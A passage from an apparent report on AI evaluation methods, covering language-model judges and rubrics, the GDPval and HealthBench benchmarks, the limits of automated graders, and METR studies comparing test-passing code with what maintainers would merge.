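People's preferences between two models were much steadier than their opinions of what was acceptable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A developer who wants to track progress over several years can therefore compare each new system with a fixed old one. If the evaluation needs a pass rate, people can regrade a fixed set of old outputs alongside each new batch, and the change in those grades shows how far the standard has moved. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models in this way, the average rise for each model fell from 1.40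 to 0.19 points a month.

A written rubric doesn't get stricter unless someone revises it, which keeps scores comparable from year to year. But a 2023 rubric for judging whether an answer is "acceptable" may no longer match what users accept.

### Three ways to divide the work

Dietz compares three ways for people and a language model to share the grading.

| Arrangement | What people do | Main weakness |
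|---|---|---|
| People verify | Look at the model's verdict and correct it if they disagree | Anchoring: they tend to accept verdicts that are wrong |
| People grade blind | Grade the output without seeing a verdict | It is slow and tiring, and a single score for a long answer is hard to give and hard to interpret |
| People write the criteria | List what a good answer contains, and leave the model to look for each item | The model can't reward anything missing from the list, and it may apply the list wrongly |

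Dietz favours the third and has built a prototype for it. An expert reads some answers with the systems' names hidden, highlights useful passages and takes notes. For a question about global demand for avocados, the expert might note that this demand has increased crime in Mexico. A language model then turns the note into a precise question to ask of every answer. The expert marks each item as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. A preview shows which answers would get credit for the item, so the expert can reword it if it matches too many or too few. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, similarly uses rubrics written by physicians.

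The expert forms an opinion before seeing any suggestion from the model, which avoids anchoring. Dietz also argues that the preview prevents criteria drift, because experts notice surprising results while they are still writing. But the preview can only use existing answers, so a later system gets no credit for a valuable new point until someone adds it to the list. Dietz describes how the tool works but does not test whether its scores are more accurate than those from the other two arrangements.

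A language model can also make mistakes when matching text to a written rule. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) used a language model to search job advertisements for signs that employers wanted communication skills. Under the prompt's rules, a single mention of mentoring counted only if the advertisement elaborated on it or contained other evidence of communication. The model sometimes applied such rules inconsistently, even after careful refinement of the prompt.

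An evaluator who chooses the third arrangement therefore still needs some blind grading to make statistical corrections and to test whether the model applies the criteria as their authors intended.

### How much instructions help

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested how much a judge improves when given more detailed criteria. They used eight datasets with human grades on 34 qualities, such as fluency, completeness and surprise. The first prompt asked only for a quality score. The second also named the specific quality, and the third added a definition and a description of every score, such as "The story is full of absurd things" for 1 out of 5 on logic. The table shows the average correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades.

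| Judge | Quality in general | Name of the quality | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Naming the quality helped most of the models, but the full rubric added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo and made Phi-3 worse. The two smallest models gained more. Rubrics were also more useful for creative stories, where people grade unusual qualities such as surprise. On one collection of stories, the average correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.34. A model can presumably apply "fluent" reasonably well without a definition, but it can't infer what a particular group of graders meant by "surprising".

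The researchers also tried a method without instructions, measuring each text's perplexity, which is how unlikely its wording is according to a language model. For qualities such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human grades, compared with 0.44 for the judges' scores. A judge asked about fluency may therefore be partly measuring how closely the text resembles the judge's training data.

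Instructions can make a large difference when they clear up a misunderstanding. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, asked models to score the toxicity of a shop chatbot's replies from 1 (very toxic) to 5 (polite). They measured the models' agreement with human graders using Krippendorff's alpha, which works on the same scale as kappa. With a short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.54. Reversing its scores raised alpha to 0.39, so the model had often read the scale backwards, giving toxic replies high scores. With the longer guidelines written for the human graders, which state that 1 is the worst score and 5 the best, alpha rose to 0.64. For the other two qualities in the study, bias and personalisation, the longer guidelines improved agreement for some models and reduced it for others.

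*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions tend to make a judge's scores more consistent when someone rewords the prompt. This may be a further benefit of such instructions, one that a single comparison with people doesn't show.

### The grading scale

Judges don't always treat a score of 4 out of 5 as equivalent to 8 out of 10, though the two should mean the same. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All of them could give fractional scores, so the shorter scales did not limit precision.

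Overall, the models' average scores were closest to the students' on the 0–5 scale and furthest on the 0–10 scale. The researchers measured how closely the scores themselves matched, not just their order. But the best scale differed between benchmarks, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items.

The models' own consistency varied more clearly across tasks. A model's scores on different scales matched well when the criteria were fairly objective, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, but much less well for chatbot answers and summaries. An evaluator who changes the scale halfway through a project therefore can't simply rescale the old scores. Any sample of human ratings used to correct the model's scores should use the same scale and prompt as the final evaluation.

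### Examples in the prompt

A developer can also show the judge a few graded answers. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found that the balance of good and bad examples can distort the judge's verdicts. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared answers about videos with reference answers and returned yes or no. The researchers changed only the four examples in the prompt. Two people had graded the same 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

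| Examples in the prompt | Pass rate, NExT-QA | Pass rate, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human grades | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When the judge was given mostly positive examples, its pass rate was 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but it stayed close to the human rate with mostly negative ones. The researchers think the judge is already biased towards yes, so positive examples strengthen that bias, while negative examples first have to offset it.

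Only one set of examples in the experiment had mostly yes verdicts, and that set also had a different mix of question types. A second test with a single example in the prompt supports the explanation, because systems scored 5 to 7 points higher on average when the example was a yes. But the researchers did not try four negative examples, which might have lowered the pass rate, and they tested only one small judge.

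A developer who wants to show the judge what a good answer looks like could easily make the mistake of choosing only good answers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using equal numbers of good and bad answers and averaging the results over several sets of examples. A judge can have a nearly correct pass rate and still grade many answers wrongly. With one "yes" example and three "no" examples, the judge's pass rate on NExT-QA was only 1.5 points too high, but it wrongly passed 33 of the 200 answers and wrongly failed 30.

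### Judges trained on human grades

People can also train a judge to learn their standards from a large set of grades, without writing any rules. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that a judge trained this way inherits the graders' biases and inconsistencies. If the grades come from crowdworkers who trust confident answers, the judge will probably favor those answers too.

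Ordinary training changes the model itself. Janusko and colleagues instead used **soft prompt tuning**, which takes less computation and leaves the model unchanged. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. Soft prompt tuning puts extra lists, 32 in this study, in front of the prompt and adjusts them until the model's scores match the human grades as closely as possible. A developer can store a separate set of these lists for each quality and retrain a set when standards change.

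The training data consisted of 9,615 chatbot replies, each graded by three people for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Tuning improved all four models' agreement with people on all three qualities. After tuning, Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on every quality.

The comparison with the GPT models is less impressive than it sounds because they received only the short rubric. The longer guidelines alone had raised Qwen 3.5 9B's alpha for toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76, so they might have improved the GPT models too. The researchers also trained two versions of each tuned judge and reported the one that did better on the test data, which slightly inflates the results. But the tuned judges also beat untuned versions of the same models that were given the longer guidelines, so the human grades taught them something the written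 instructions had not.

Some of what the tuned models learned applied only to the chatbot. On ToxiGen, a separate collection of toxic and harmless texts, the tuned Qwen 3.5 9B had an alpha of 0.62, and the next best model reached 0.41. Qwen 3.5 9B did just as well when the researchers removed the written rubric, so its standard existed only as learned numbers, which no one can read or dispute as they could a rubric.

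### How trained judges age

A judge trained on the answers of existing models later has to grade the answers of new ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well this works on difficult maths problems. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. They then tested the judges on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. The table shows the range of results for three judge models and three training methods. A verdict counted as accurate only if the judge picked the correct answer both when it came first and when it came second.

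| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old judge: newer answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 points |
| Newer answers: retrained judge instead of old one | +0.3 to +7.6 points |
| Older answers: retrained judge instead of old one | −3.3 to +2.1 points |
| Problems absent from the training data instead of familiar ones | −10.2 to +0.6 points |

The newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot, so the first row doesn't prove that the judges had become outdated. The second row is better evidence, since both judges graded the same answers and the one trained on newer answers always did better. Retraining also did little harm to the grading of older answers, so a developer can usually replace the old judge completely, and doesn't need to train the new one from scratch. In a smaller test, training the old judge further on newer answers brought it to within about 3 points of a judge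 trained only on those answers, and almost level with it for two of the three models.

New problems often reduced judges' performance more than new models did. Nearly every judge did worse on problems it had not seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models. Accuracy on familiar questions therefore tends to overstate how well a judge will do on a new benchmark.

Singh and colleagues could retrain their judges without new human grades because the correct answers to the maths problems were already known. A judge of medical advice or writing style would need new human grades each time it was retrained.

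### Testing the finished judge

None of these methods removed the disagreement between judges and people, and their effects varied so much between models and tasks that a published improvement is a poor guide to how well a method will work elsewhere. To measure the errors that remain with a better design, people still have to grade a sample of each system's outputs.

This sample must be separate from the grades that shaped the judge. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on 20 human-graded outputs and keeps the one that agrees most often with the human grades. If every prompt's true agreement rate is 80% and the prompts' mistakes are unrelated, the chosen prompt will on average appear to agree about 93% of the time. The extra 13 points are luck, and they will disappear on the next 20 outputs. Tools like EvalGen have the same problem because they select checks by how well they match a few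 grades.

Human work on a judge reduces the number of human grades needed later for the same precision. When a judge and people pass the same share of answers, kappa equals the correlation between their grades, which limits how much human grading the judge can save. On questions that Llama 3.3 70B could not answer, giving it a human reference answer raised its kappa from 0.13 to 0.69. If those figures held for a single system's answers, a developer who wanted the precision of 100 human grades would need at least 98 with the original judge and at least 52 with the improved one.

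## GDPval and HealthBench: expert grading and its automated substitutes

OpenAI's GDPval and HealthBench benchmarks both rely on professional judgement, but at different stages. For GDPval, experts compare the finished work of each model OpenAI tests. For HealthBench, physicians wrote down in advance what good answers should contain, and a language model checks each new answer against their lists.

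### Comparing professional work

GDPval covers 44 occupations, including software developers and audio technicians. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work, along with the deliverable for each one, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220. Each published task took professionals nearly seven hours on average.

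To test a model on the published tasks, OpenAI collected three attempts at each task and had three experts from the same occupation grade each attempt. The experts saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. This produced nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model.

The *GDPval* paper reports that experts needed 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which would cost $86 at median wages. If every comparison took that long, testing one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. The estimate of hours is very rough because an expert may rank several deliverables in one session. At one hour per comparison, the total would be about 2,000 hours, or a full working year for one person.

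Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original test. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 points. But nine comparisons share each task, and a task that suits a model will raise its ratings in all nine. In the extreme case where those nine always agreed, the margin would be nearly 7 points.

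The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but didn't change their style, and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name. Experts judged appearance as well as substance. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, mainly its formatting, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

A win rate counts every loss equally, however bad the work was. OpenAI asked other experts to review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work.

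### OpenAI's automated grader

OpenAI also trained an automated judge, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. The agreement rate was 66% between this judge and experts, and 71% among experts. These rates show less agreement than they seem to, because OpenAI gave half credit when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner, so a judge that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

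Experts agreed most with each other, and with the automated judge, on the weakest models. GPT-4o's work won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so a judge that always chose the professional's work would agree with experts most of the time. Agreement was lower on strong models, which are the ones developers mostly want to compare.

The judge agreed less with experts on work from capable OpenAI models. OpenAI links this to evidence that models favour their own output, which is a plausible explanation for a judge based on GPT-5. But agreement falls whether a judge is too generous or too harsh, so this result alone doesn't show which way the judge is biased, or by how much.

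The judge couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, which the agreement figures exclude. It had no internet access, could run only Python code, and had trouble with sounds other than speech. These gaps are concentrated in certain kinds of work, so a developer would learn little from this judge about how well a model edits music, for example.

A judge this weak can't save much expert time either. If experts' verdicts on a strong model split evenly between wins and losses, 66% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.3. Combining the judge with expert grades would then save at most about 10% of the comparisons, far less than the half that the factor-of-two limit allows. OpenAI has released the judge publicly, but it recommends expert comparisons and doesn't consider the judge a full substitute for them.

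### GDPval-AA: a ranking without human graders

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs GDPval-AA, which uses the 220 published GDPval tasks but leaves all the grading to language models. Every model works on the tasks with the same tools, including web search and a computer for running code. For each comparison, the company draws one judge from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The exception is tasks that involve audio or video, which Gemini always judges. The judge receives the task, the reference files and two models' submissions, labelled A and B at random, and picks the better one.

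The company first spreads comparisons evenly across tasks, judges and opponents. It then focuses on comparing models with similar ratings, because comparing a very strong model with a very weak one provides little information. A statistical model similar to Arena's converts the verdicts into scores.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives these scores for the leading models in late 2026, with each model at its best setting:

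| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ±24 |

The top three are practically tied, and every interval except Qwen4 Max's overlaps with the leader's.

Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, and the judges compare models only with one another. A score of 1866 therefore doesn't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 does the work as well as a professional, which is what GDPval's experts judged.

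The company reports no check of these rankings against human experts in its methodology or on its leaderboard. OpenAI's 66% figure can't substitute for such a check, because it describes a different judge comparing a model's work with a professional's. Two leading models may also produce more similar work than a model and a person do, which would make the comparison harder.

Using three judges from different companies should reduce self-preference. If one judge gives its own model family an extra 6 points of win rate and grades a third of the comparisons, the family gains about 2 points overall, or roughly 14 points on the rating scale. That is small, but larger than the gap between first and second place. The ranking shows no sign that this bias dominates, since Meta and Kimi rank second and third without a judge on the panel, while OpenAI has a judge but no model in the top 15.

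A bias that all three judges share is harder to detect. The statistical model gives each judge a quality rating, which the company estimates from past GDPval-AA verdicts. These verdicts all come from language models, so the rating can show that one judge is more erratic than the others, but not that all three score polished formatting too highly.

Expert judgments also led Artificial Analysis to change a legal benchmark that it runs with the company Harvey. Harvey asked experts to choose between thorough answers and found that fabricated claims strongly influenced their choices. The two companies then added a separate check for such claims, and one serious fabrication now reduces a task's main score to zero. Artificial Analysis looked for self-preference among the benchmark's three judges and found very little.

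GDPval-AA no longer counts towards the company's overall Intelligence Index. The largest part of the index's score for professional work now comes from AA-Briefcase, which combines pairwise comparisons with pass-or-fail criteria.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

Comparing finished work requires a new judgement for every model. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, avoids this by having physicians write the grading criteria once. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations covering 26 medical specialties and 49 languages. OpenAI generated some of the conversations with AI and got others by having people try to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians' rubrics contain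 48,562 different criteria.

Each criterion carries positive or negative points. GPT-4.1 reads the conversation and the answer, and decides separately for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The score is

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the benchmark, illustrates this with a made-up case. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The table adds a second, worse answer for comparison.

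| Criterion | Points | Good answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 | Met | Met |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 | Met | Met |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends asking a professional about doses | 4 | Met | Met |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Is too technical | −2 | Not met | Not met |
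| **Score** | | 22/22 = 100% | 8/22 = 36% |

An answer that met all four positive criteria but made up clinical information would score 14 out of 22, or 64%. A physician who considered the invented information dangerous might reject the whole answer, but under the formula, points earned on other criteria can offset the penalty, so the score depends heavily on the weights.

The benchmark's score is the average score across all conversations. A complete run requires around 50,000 verdicts from the grader and no new work from physicians.

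### How well the grader matches physicians

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with those of physicians who had graded the same answers on the same criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, with a median of two physicians per case, and a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1.

F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly met criteria that the grader recognises:

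F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". It prevents a lenient grader from scoring well just because most criteria are met. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of 0.44.

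Physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. Agreement rates ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between the model and a physician. OpenAI also ranked GPT-4.1 among the physicians by how well each matched the others. GPT-4.1 typically placed between the 51st and 88th percentiles, depending on the theme, such as emergencies or uncertain diagnoses. By this standard, it applies the criteria at least as well as a typical physician.

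The 60,896 verdicts in this check cover only 34 criteria, which OpenAI applied to many conversations. Most of the benchmark's criteria each apply to only one conversation, and the check doesn't show how accurately GPT-4.1 grades those. They may be easier to grade, though this is a guess, because "mentions that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys" leaves less to interpretation than "is appropriately cautious".

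A good percentile also doesn't rule out a consistent bias, and because GPT-4.1 is the only grader, such a bias would affect the entire score. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians differed little in strictness, with differences between individuals explaining only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. Questions on which medicine itself is unsettled produced no more disagreement than others. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing information and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation in it. Most of the variation depended on the particular case in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't predict.

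### What happens when the grader changes

Inspect Evals reran parts of HealthBench with a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini. The published scores used GPT-4.1.

| Conversations in the rerun | Model | Published score | Score with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 22% |
| All 5,000 | GPT-4o | 32% | 32% |
| 250 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 38.7% |
| 250 | o1 | 42% | 39.8% |
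| 250 | o3 | 60% | 50.5% |
| 250 from the hard subset | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 20.5% |

Low scores mostly went up and high scores went down, as would happen if the judge made more mistakes in both directions. The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o shrank from 16 points to 10. Other differences between the runs may have contributed, since the models wrote new answers and four of the six reruns used small samples. But sampling error of about 2 points is too small to explain a rise from 2% to 20.5%.

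Inspect Evals had also tested three small judges, not including GPT-4.1, against the physicians' verdicts. It found no significant difference between the three, so it kept GPT-4o-mini. An evaluator who replaces the original grader therefore shouldn't compare the new scores with published ones, even if the replacement looks acceptable on the physicians' data.

### Adjusting for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%, while clear communication accounts for only 8%. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13%. Those who could read and edit answers from OpenAI's models of April 2025 scored 48%, about the same as the models alone. The gap between the unaided physicians and the models very likely exaggerates the difference in the quality of their answers, probably in part because busy physicians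 don't write everything a rubric might list.

OpenAI now reports a score adjusted for length. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark with OpenAI's graders, describes the adjustment:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

An answer of 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, keeps its raw score. A longer answer loses 2.99 percentage points for every extra 500 characters, and a shorter one gains at the same rate. For example, LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists a raw score of 55.6 for GPT-5.6 with an average answer of 1,764 characters. The adjustment adds 1.4 points, which raises the score to 57.0. If the answers averaged 4,000 characters with the same raw score, the adjusted score would be 43.6.

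Under this rule, adding 500 characters raises the score only if they earn more than 2.99 points. In the insulin example, a paragraph about needles would earn 27 points, far more than its length penalty, while a third reminder to see a doctor would lower the score. The adjustment therefore discourages padding but not useful detail that the rubric covers. However, useful detail that the rubric's writers didn't think of now lowers the score, whereas before it had no effect.

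### HealthBench Professional

In 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a smaller and harder benchmark for questions that clinicians ask. It uses conversations between physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians about patient care, documentation and medical research, according to the summary of OpenAI's paper reproduced on Wizwand. Three or more physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each conversation. OpenAI selected 525 cases from 15,079 initial conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical AI system.

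GPT-5.4 grades the answers, and the length adjustment is about half as strong, at 1.47 points per 500 characters. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
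| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Physicians did much better here than on the original benchmark, but the two scores aren't comparable because the questions, rubrics and grader all differ.

The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the benchmark on which its own product came first. GPT-5.4 grades its own answers, which could raise its score. But OpenAI chose cases partly because they were difficult for its own leading models, which should lower those models' scores relative to competitors with different weaknesses. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without physicians' grades for answers from several companies' models. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points, so a small bias could have decided their order. The 11-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians over plain GPT-5.4 is harder to attribute to these biases, because the same underlying model wrote both sets of answers.

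### Errors that the rubrics miss

Checking whether GPT-4.1 applies a criterion correctly doesn't show whether the rubric contains the right criteria. Suppose an answer recommends the right painkiller at a hundred times the safe dose. If the rubric's only criterion is that the answer recommends that painkiller, physicians and GPT-4.1 will agree that the criterion is met, and the answer will get full marks.

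In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical benchmark. Another model then inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The errors came from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications, invented studies and failures to recognise an emergency. Each benchmark's own grader then scored both versions using the benchmark's rubric.

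On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie, meaning that the error didn't change the score. The researchers summarised the results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties. This measure is 1 if the original always scores higher and 0.5 if the rubric does no better than chance. HealthBench reached 0.599, so the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the version with the error did. HealthBench Professional was close to chance.

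Twelve reviewers, mainly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs and judged in 80% of their assessments that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They disagreed most about invented evidence, overconfidence, extra diagnoses and needless urgency. They were unanimous about errors in doses and in numerical thresholds, such as blood pressure targets, but these were among the errors that the rubrics detected least often.

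Ties were still the most common result when Farrow and colleagues graded the HealthBench answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, so a better grader wouldn't solve the problem. The content of the rubrics mattered more than the choice of grader. Criteria written for a particular question detected more errors than general ones, but only if they mentioned the altered fact. The HealthBench Professional rubrics contain about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench, so most facts in an answer have no criterion that could catch a mistake.

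The researchers also tested two remedies. Adding a criterion for each type of error caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments, but the grader also flagged many real studies as invented, especially those published after its training. The other remedy was to split an answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each. Among 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, this method caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. No one had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong.

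The experiment shows that a high HealthBench score is weak evidence that an answer contains no dangerous mistake. This problem could grow if developers train models on such rubrics, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that doing so made medical answers more complete but less accurate. The experiment doesn't show how far HealthBench scores are from physicians' judgments of real answers, because inserted errors may be easier or harder to detect than the mistakes models make on their own, and current models may make few of the more glaring kinds of error.

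### Where the human effort goes

| | GDPval with experts | GDPval-AA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people do once | Supply tasks and their own deliverables | Nothing beyond GDPval's tasks | Write the criteria and check the grader |
| What each new model requires | About 1,980 expert comparisons | Automated comparisons with other models | About 50,000 automated verdicts |
| Expert time for each new model | Very roughly 2,000 hours | None | None |
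| What the score means | How often the work matches or beats a professional's | How often the work beats other models' | How much of the rubric the answers satisfy |

HealthBench's approach soon takes less expert time than GDPval's as the number of models grows. If physicians needed five minutes to write and check each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, they would work about 4,000 hours in total, however many models were tested. At one hour per comparison, GDPval's experts would spend about that long on two models and nearly 20,000 hours on ten.

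GDPval's experts can mark down a spreadsheet whose totals don't add up, even if nobody wrote a criterion about totals. But they may also miss the mistake, or prefer the spreadsheet because it looks better, and the win rate records only their preference.

GDPval-AA requires no human effort to evaluate each model and uses no human-written rubric. Its AI judges can respond to anything in a submission, as an expert can, but their own standards determine the result. If all three judges miss the same kind of error, such as a wrong assumption in a financial forecast, models that make that error persuasively will rank higher than they should.

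The arrangements also differ in how easily an evaluator can correct grading errors. In GDPval, experts compare work from each new model, so OpenAI could use their judgments to measure the automated judge's bias on that model and subtract it. HealthBench and GDPval-AA produce no human grades for a new model. Physicians checked GPT-4.1's grading on answers from earlier models, and its error rates may differ on newer ones. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask physicians to grade some of the new answers, both on the rubric's criteria and as a whole, because grading by the rubric alone would miss errors it doesn't cover, such as the hundredfold dose.

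## Human audits of what automated checks pass and flag

People can find out how well an automated check works in practice by reviewing the outputs it passed, to count the bad ones it missed, and the outputs it flagged, to count the false alarms. The best evidence on false passes comes from software, where the check is usually a set of tests rather than a language model.

### Code that passes its tests

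A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, one test calls a text function to get the first three characters of "hello" and checks that it returns "hel".

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares this kind of grading with human review. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. METR graded the agent's code with hidden tests that the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

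METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four had passed every test, but all 15 needed more work before they could be merged into the project's code. The table shows how often the reviewers found each problem.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
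| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The attempts that passed were much more likely to work, but they had the other problems about as often as the attempts that failed. One passing attempt, a function for cutting up text that contains emoji, worked just like the developer's version. But the agent had written needlessly long code, ignored a function the project already had, and failed to provide adequate tests and documentation.

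METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to repair that attempt, 26 minutes on average for the four that passed, and 42 minutes on average for all 15. An attempt that passes its tests may therefore still save a developer about two thirds of the work. These estimates are very rough, and METR's staff made them, not the projects' developers. The sample of passing attempts is also very small. Even if half of all passing attempts were ready to merge, there would be a 6% chance of finding none among four.

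### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) ran a larger study with maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects, in which each task has tests from the original developers. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 tasks, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

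The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. The AI figures below are averages across the five models, calculated from METR's counts and the gap it reports between the two measures.

| | AI patches | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 56% | 100% |
| Acceptable to maintainers | 21% | 68% |

Maintainers would have merged about 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests. They also rejected 32% of the human patches, so some of the rejections reflect differences in taste or strictness. To adjust for this, METR divides the AI merge rate by the 68% merge rate for human patches, which gives an adjusted AI merge rate of about 55%.

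The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's patches fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker.

METR reports no repair times for these patches, but it asked the maintainers how close each one was to being ready. If patches rated at least 80% ready count as successes, the share of tasks on which the AI models succeeded rises from 21% to about 32%.

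The choice of grader greatly affects estimates of what a model can do. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by tests but only 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. It is less clear whether the choice also affects estimates of progress. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year and far from statistically significant.

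### How much the rejections show

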